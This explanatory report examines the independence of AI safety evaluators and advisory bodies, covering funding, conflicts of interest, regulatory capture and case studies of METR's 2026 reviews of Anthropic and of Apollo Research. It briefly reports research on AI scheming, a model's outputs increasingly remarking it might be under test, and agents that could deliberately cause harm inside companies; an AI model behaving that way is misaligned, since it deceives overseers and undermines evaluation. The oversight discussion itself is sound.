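# Independent advisory bodies on AI safety: who funds them, who sits on them, and whether regulators can trust them

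## What an advisory body is and what its independence consists of

An advisory body on AI safety is an organisation or panel that gives governments and the public findings or advice about the dangers of AI systems. It cannot issue binding orders, and it does not sell the systems it assesses. Examples include non-profit groups that test AI models, scientific panels, expert committees attached to ministries, and policy institutes. Governments turn to these bodies because the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold most of the evidence about them. How far a regulator can rely on the advice depends on the body's independence, which has several parts, and a body can have some of them without the others.

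### Regulators, companies, evaluators and advisory bodies

An advisory body writes reports or makes recommendations that nobody has to follow. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, for example, can describe a risk to governments but cannot order a company to reduce it. A regulator has legal power over companies. The European Commission, for instance, enforces the European Union's AI Act and can fine companies that break it. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, develops the most capable AI models. An evaluator, such as the US non-profit METR, is an outside organisation that tests those models or examines a developer's safety practices.

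The last two roles overlap. METR, for example, is both an evaluator and an advisory body, because it publishes findings that it has no power to enforce.

Non-binding advice can still influence a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and the agency is free to ignore them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA acted in line with its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval than its advisers were. It also asked fewer committees for a vote over time.

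### Why governments need outside advice

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but far fewer people can see how the company trained it, what the internal tests found or who approved the release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rest on public information, which rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. They expect the gap between what companies and outsiders know to widen, because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally or hold back details that would help criminals. Systems made of several interacting models are also hard to understand from their outputs alone, and those outputs may become deceptive as capabilities grow.

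Expertise is also concentrated in the AI industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry with so much control over data, computing power, skilled people and research funding that it has become difficult to do critical research without its involvement.

Governments have to get some of their advice on AI safety from the companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, regard some industry participation in policymaking as inevitable and even desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. But the companies have a stake in the advice they give. They compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own models are safe enough to release, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

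According to the same account, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, both government testing bodies, found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for evaluators, including METR, that would gain from a larger market for audits, so its case for auditing deserves somewhat less weight. Its description of who holds the evidence does not depend on that case.

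### The five parts of independence

*Payment* is the source of a body's money and the conditions attached to it. Brundage and colleagues hold that an evaluator's fee should never depend on its findings. They add that this rule is not enough, since an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. They also want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions typically set the threshold for heavy reliance at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which an AI evaluator could easily exceed because there are so few frontier companies to work for.

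*Appointment* is the power to choose advisers and to keep or remove them. With this power, a company can choose a lenient evaluator, and a minister can fill a panel with allies. Whoever funds a body often appoints its members too, but a government can fund a panel and let a scientific academy choose the members.

*Ties* are the advisers' own connections to the interests they judge, such as shares, past or hoped-for jobs, consulting work and friendships. A tie that could bias an adviser's judgement, or could reasonably appear to, is a conflict of interest. Some important ties are indirect. The FDA's rules concentrate on advisers' direct financial links to industry, but *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one adviser representing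 patients or consumers was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these links changed any votes.

*Access* concerns who controls what the advisers may see. Even an evaluator that charges a frontier AI company nothing needs the company's permission to examine its systems. These companies usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing and scope of the work.

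*Publication* is control over what appears and when. A redaction right lets a company remove non-public information, such as trade secrets, from an outside report before release. It differs from editorial control, which is the power to decide what the report concludes. Heavy redaction can come close to editorial control, because a conclusion is easy to dismiss when its supporting evidence has been removed.

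### Four routes of capture

Capture is the process by which a body comes to serve the interest it was meant to judge. The idea grew out of the study of regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits from it most. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to technology companies and treats AI as especially exposed to capture because it combines rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources.

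Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. In their view, anyone who alleges it should give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interests, and show that the industry sought this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. An industry's satisfaction with a rule does not prove capture, since good rules can suit an industry too. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or a completely new regime would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. An advisory body under weak capture would presumably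 still publish useful reports, but they would be gentler than the evidence warranted.

Advisory bodies matter to this theory as intermediaries. Wei and colleagues call capture indirect when an industry sways policymakers by influencing academics, think tanks or the media. Carpenter and Moss accept that trade unions or activists can also capture a regulator, and the same reasoning applies to a donor or government that supports an advisory body.

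Money is the oldest way to compromise an overseer's independence. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, gives the example of the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded partly by fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have tried to attract them by promising lax rules. An evaluator with one dominant client faces a similar temptation to be lenient.

The prospect of a future job can influence advisers even if nobody has made them an offer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have examined. Moves of this kind can be common. Kwak cites 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

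An industry can use information to gain influence by flooding an agency with more technical material than its staff can check, or by limiting what outsiders see. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of flooding in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. This result covers only public comments, not private meetings, and does not show whether companies limit what outsiders see. That is the greater danger for an evaluator that can examine only what a company agrees to show.

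A shared outlook is the hardest route to see. Kwak, who calls it cultural capture, argues that officials lean toward the views of people they identify with, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Some of his evidence comes from experiments that did not involve regulators. In one, Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. He also says that when a bank executive mistook a visitor from a bank regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency in 2010, the visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you".

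Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 studies in *Cultural capture among regulators* and concluded that cultural capture is usually a greater threat than bribery in established democracies. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people can nearly always give respectable reasons for their beliefs.

A body can close one of these routes and leave another open. An evaluator may refuse all company money and still depend on the company for evidence. Professors with secure posts may need neither fees nor jobs from industry, yet have spent their careers among the people who now run its laboratories. A government testing unit with full legal access may employ staff who expect to join a developer within two years. For this reason, Kwak objects to rules that guard only against material self-interest, which prevent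 bribery and similar conduct but not other kinds of influence.

Researchers disagree about how far capture has gone in AI. Birhane and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture, report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, and urge policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. The later date of the Birhane study may explain part of the difference, and its method explains another part. Counting mechanisms in press reports shows that companies use many tactics, but not that policy shifted as a result, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss would ask for. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

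### Being independent and being seen to be independent

An adviser's apparent independence may not match their actual independence. Accountants have long dealt with this problem, and they judge independence partly by what an imagined outsider would conclude. Under IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), an international code, the test is whether a reasonable and informed third party, weighing the facts available at the time, would accept that the safeguards deal with threats to independence. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, still uses this test. The outsider knows the facts, so neither a baseless rumour nor the accountant's sincere belief in their own fairness affects the result.

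A regulator needs its advisers to be independent in both senses. If they are biased but look independent, the regulator will make bad decisions with confidence. If they are unbiased but look compromised, the regulator may be unable to use even sound advice, because a company that dislikes the decision can attack the source. US agencies also have to consider how their decisions will fare in court. Love, in a study of 854 federal rules cited by Tran and colleagues, argues that agencies acknowledge outside comments partly to build a record that will survive legal challenge.

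The FDA recognises the distinction in its procedures. Its draft guidance treats an adviser's active role in an organisation with financial links to a drug's maker as an "appearance issue", which does not require the adviser to step aside. The agency can authorise such advisers to take part, but it has never published these authorisations, according to Kanter and Mankowitz.

A body can be independent in either sense without being neutral. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction between an honest broker, who gives policymakers more options to consider, and an issue advocate, who uses evidence to narrow the options. An issue advocate can do this without being beholden to anyone. For US charities, being "nonpartisan" includes a legal bar on taking part in election campaigns, but they can still hold policy views.

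### What the common safeguards can and cannot do

Disclosure, recusal, cooling-off periods and divestment deal with advisers' outside ties, but they don't give advisers access to evidence or the right to publish it.

Disclosure means telling the public, or the body that appointed an adviser, about the adviser's ties. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. The other safeguards depend on it, since nobody can demand recusal over a shareholding they don't know about. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people who learned of an adviser's conflict discounted the advice too little, and disclosure could make the advice worse because advisers who had disclosed felt freer to exaggerate. Other experiments have been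 more encouraging, but *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. It considers disclosed conflicts still dangerous where bias is unintentional. A shared outlook produces this kind of bias.

Recusal is an adviser's withdrawal from a matter in which they have a conflict of interest. It works well when the conflict is narrow, as when one member of a large panel has consulted for one company, but badly when the conflict touches most of the agenda or the conflicted person is the one who understands the subject. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* described in 2006 how the FDA regularly waived advisers' conflicts. One ground for doing so was that the need for their services outweighed the risk. AI has few specialists, so its advisory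 bodies will often meet the same argument.

A cooling-off period is a fixed time a person must wait before moving between a company and a body that assesses it. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply in both directions. The delay makes a future job a weaker reward for a favorable report, and it gives former employees some distance from their old projects. It does little about friendships or habits of thought, which can last longer than any period a rule is likely to set. Long periods also keep out the people with the most recent knowledge. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent company employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such history.

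Divestment is the sale or other disposal of a financial stake. It is the only one of the four safeguards that ends a financial conflict outright, though an adviser who sells every share may still hope for a job at the company. It can also be impractical. Many AI specialists hold equity in frontier AI companies, and while a company is private, its former employees may be unable to sell at short notice. Publicly traded shares are easier to sell, but index funds buy them, so an adviser with an ordinary pension may own a small stake in the company under review. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They ask lead auditors to disclose indirect holdings and leave more detailed rules on these to later work.

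## METR: an evaluator funded by donations that depends on companies for access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. It studies the most advanced AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It has since commented on several US government proposals, and in September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents.

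METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models and internal records, and they put conditions on what it may publish. Its experience shows how far independent funding can protect an evaluator when the companies control the evidence.

### Donations, government money and free model use

METR relies mainly on donations and says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Some other evaluators, such as Apollo Research and Epoch AI, do accept fees from them. METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which presumably includes gifts that an employee routes through a foundation. As worded, the ban does not cover former employees or outside investors. Some philanthropic donors also hold stakes in AI companies, which raises a separate question about independence.

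METR's first large-scale funding, announced in October 2024, came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden run for groups of donors. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

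With this many supporters, METR should be able to survive the loss of most of them. But its list of donors gives names without amounts, so nobody reading it can tell whether one donor provides a large share of the budget, or apply the kind of threshold that other professions use for reliance on a single client. Small donors, at least, have little power over METR. According to its *Why donate?*, gifts through the donation platform every.org arrive in batches, with no restrictions on how METR spends them.

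METR also receives public money. The UK AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Under that contract, METR advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. This gives the regulator scarce expertise, but it might also make companies more guarded with METR, since they could one day have to answer to the office over those risks.

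The companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator has to use a company's model to test it, but free use for METR's own engineering is closer to a subsidy. If a company withdrew it, METR would have to pay for the tokens or do less work. The $71 million presumably makes that threat weaker than it would be for a small research group. METR doesn't state the value of the tokens in this disclosure, so outsiders cannot judge how much losing them would hurt.

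METR's stated policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest from its staff's personal ties where possible and to disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

METR also has an intellectual stake in what it judges, which none of these rules address. It prototyped the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability, and in September 2023 it explained why it found such "responsible scaling policies" promising. Many developers, including Anthropic, later adopted such policies. When METR judges whether a model has crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy, it works within a framework it helped invent. METR can still find, and has found, that a company applied the framework badly, but it may be slower than an outsider to conclude that the framework itself is inadequate.

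### Who controlled the text

In 2026 METR worked under several different sets of publication terms, some of which gave companies a great deal of power over its reports.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May. The exercise examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning those models wrote out as they worked, and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company could decide which non-public evidence to approve for use.

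An approval rule favours secrecy slightly more than a redaction right does, because evidence stays out of the public report until the company agrees to include it. METR tried to reduce this problem by stating that, apart from the cases noted in the report, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. This helps a regulator see where the gaps are, but only METR and the companies know whether the statement is right.

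METR (2026) described in February how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model or which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions give companies a reason to share sensitive material, but they also prevent many of METR's own staff from checking their colleagues' work on the most sensitive projects. METR has reason to worry about leaks. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

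METR worked with Anthropic repeatedly during the year, mostly by reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers its models may pose and argues that they are acceptable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and development and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

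An evaluator whose priority was keeping its access would have had reason to soften that verdict. Anthropic did not end the relationship over it, and later gave METR much more access. One episode does not prove that METR would always be as frank, or that every company would react as Anthropic did, but it is better evidence of independence than a policy statement.

The terms for later work that year were still weak. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, before its release and published a summary on 1 September. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic included in its published documentation for the model. METR could have refused to sign, which would have seriously embarrassed Anthropic. But readers of the summary cannot tell which wording came from METR and which from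 Anthropic. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

Anthropic had even more power over a short review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

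This clean record offers limited reassurance because the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed to appear. A company that used its veto to block the worst review could have the same series of unredacted reviews as one that never interfered. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked any reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms to govern later projects.

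### Working inside Anthropic

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its employees. Such embedded evaluators work inside a frontier AI company instead of testing its products from outside. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

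Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to let outside evaluators examine the company in depth and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

The company also expected evaluators not to hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement fairly well, since it takes no fees or employee donations. The operational requirement is harder to meet, because a team that works on Anthropic's computers in its offices depends on the company every day. Much of METR's other research also uses free tokens from the industry.

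Embedding also raises the risk of cultural capture, since the evaluators spend months among the company's researchers. But an evaluator who stays outside has to rely on documents that the company selects, and cannot easily ask the researchers what a number means.

Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. Besides METR, it was working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Using several evaluators could let them check one another if they saw the same evidence, but it could also make each one easier to replace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability became the main difficulty with METR's next publication.

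### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Governments have reason to care, because a company whose models help build their successors could produce dangerous capabilities faster than outsiders can assess them.

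METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

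METR called the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented", in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The material included measurements from the main stages of training, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations and that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

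Anthropic did narrow the work in one respect. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This power differs from redaction because an evaluator can tell readers roughly what a redacted finding covered, while a cancelled check produces no finding at all. Because METR disclosed the cancellation, regulators at least know that the question remains open. A government might well want the answer, since how a company divides its computing power is one test of its claims about how seriously it takes safety.

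One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

METR's response to this conflict of interest was better than disclosure alone, because a second person could correct any bias in the analysis. But a reviewer can do little about questions that a conflicted evaluator never thought to ask, and in a small team one member's work can affect much of the result. Removing the person entirely would have been safer, but they would have been hard to replace, since few people have the skills for this work and Anthropic wants to hire many of those who do.

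### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

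The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than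 other companies' models. The best models are also nearing the maximum score on the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

METR's access affected this part of the work. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could have explained the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models, which only an evaluator with Anthropic's permission could have used, made that explanation much less plausible.

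METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas, while another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

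Staff who voted in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which was consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's survey in May and kept an unreliable number from determining the result.

The estimate seems to have been higher than METR's staff expected. Mowshowitz says the team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evaluators who change their minds are less likely to have read their own views into the evidence. But they changed their minds partly because of material that Anthropic supplied and the public cannot see, which makes Anthropic's choice of what to show them more important.

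### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. In return, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of the publication, METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

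METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR had seen but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. METR said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, but that the table and notes in the text covered all the important ones.

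These omissions affect the main conclusion. The published index results are compatible with an acceleration of 1.1 times, which is almost none, and with one of almost three times. METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence, much of which readers cannot see. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but without seeing the evidence, readers can accept it only by trusting METR.

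A reader has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to read it. Two careful evaluators with the same documents might therefore have reached different estimates. METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

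Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made a similar case in a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

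The argument has some merit. A rival that learned which methods had sped up Anthropic's research, or which obstacles remained, could save months of work, and a faster race would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same argument applies to almost any good evidence on this subject, because the facts that best explain why a company is speeding up are also the most useful to its competitors. If companies always keep those facts secret, the public will have little evidence for the most important findings.

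Anthropic's explanation for the redactions also suits its commercial interests, and outsiders cannot separate the safety motive from the commercial one without seeing the redacted material. METR could judge better than anyone else whether the redactions went further than safety required, but according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

None of this shows that Anthropic shaped the conclusion. The company broadly agreed with it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before is a warning to regulators, but investors may welcome it. The assessment was therefore a weaker test of METR's independence than a disagreement between the two would have been.

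### The companion review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published such a disagreement on the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August risk report. METR had read both the public version and a longer private one. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

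The private version was less definite than the public one. In the public text, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private text, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

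Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the line and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. A government official who read only the public report could not have noticed these omissions. METR could point them out because it had access to the private version and was willing to embarrass the company that gave it this access, and because Anthropic did not use its redaction right to stop it. Anthropic could have done so, since the private estimate was non-public and the company had the same right to remove non-public information from this review as from the main assessment.

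METR's staff can also publish their own views. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, wrote separately that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Her remark goes further than the companion review, which concerned the July models and called a crossing plausible. Such personal statements give the public a franker account than an institution may want to sign, but a company could also cite them as evidence that its evaluators had made up their minds.

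### A parliamentary request for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked on what basis the company had made the redactions. The committee was examining the acceleration that METR had described, and it could not check METR's estimate for itself without the removed evidence.

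Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White repeated Anthropic's earlier reasons, that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". White also confirmed that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called the findings serious and said that the committee was right to look into them.

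Both of Anthropic's reasons are better arguments against publishing the material than against showing it in confidence to a committee of legislators, who do not compete with the company. Each additional reader does add some risk of a leak, but White did not make that argument or say whether Anthropic had considered a confidential briefing. The letter also included no offer to let a second evaluator examine the same evidence, which would have given the committee another opinion without revealing any secrets to Parliament.

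The UK government helps to fund METR through the AI Security Institute, and White praised Anthropic's work with the same institute in the letter. Neither relationship gave the committee the evidence it lacked. METR's donors and public funders can pay for its analysts' time, but they cannot release Anthropic's data.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the proposal, though he credits the company with allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the investigation required them. A subpoena would let people Anthropic had not chosen see the evidence. It might also make other companies more reluctant to let METR in, because anything they voluntarily showed an evaluator could alert legislators to documents worth demanding.

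## Apollo Research and Epoch AI: assessors who accept fees from AI companies

Apollo Research and Epoch AI accept payment from frontier AI companies, which METR refuses. Apollo, which has offices in London and San Francisco, specialises in evaluating AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Epoch is a non-profit that publishes data on AI progress and builds benchmarks. Their experience helps show whether a fee itself makes an assessor less reliable or the conditions attached to it matter more.

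### Apollo's case for charging a market price

Apollo Research was initially funded by donations. When it launched in 2023, it had a team of eight and estimated that it was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. It later took on paid work, including a contract to develop deception tests for the UK government's AI institute.

By November 2025, Apollo Research was asking its clients to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should follow the model of larger, established industries, where assessors expect payment for their work. Apollo describes this as the arrangement for now and leaves room for other mechanisms once the field matures. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that work inside AI companies may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.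 The companies can easily afford those resources, and it seems fair that they should pay for checks on the risks they create.

Apollo published four rules to limit the resulting conflicts of interest:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation must step aside from evaluating it.
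- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The recusal rule is stricter than METR's policy, which allows a person with a conflict of interest to take part if METR discloses the conflict. But the rule covers only financial interests, and it is unclear from the published wording whether a job offer counts as one.

Even with the ban on contingent pay, Apollo may fear losing the next contract, and no published rule limits how much of its income can come from one client. OpenAI has worked with Apollo repeatedly. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and later studied ways to train models not to scheme, after which OpenAI renewed the partnership, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, which gives Apollo some reason to keep OpenAI's good opinion.

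Apollo has nevertheless published results that its clients might not have liked. When it tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, Apollo found much less misbehaviour than in earlier models, but also more frequent remarks in its output that it might be in a test, which made the good result less convincing. In December 2026 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated a new assignment inside the company as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo was willing to embarrass a repeat partner while the work was still going on, but a complaint about access does a company less harm than a finding that its model is dangerous, so it is weaker evidence of Apollo's independence than such a finding would be.

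### From charity project to company

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo expected demand for its work to grow and thought a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It paid its former non-profit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuer, so the new investors did not get charitable assets for free. Donors still fund some of its governance work and research.

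The venture firm 50Y led the first investment round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo's announcement named the investors but did not disclose the sum they invested or the size of their stakes. None of them is a frontier AI company, which is consistent with Apollo's rule against investment from organisations it evaluates. However, the rule as worded would allow investors who own shares in such a company.

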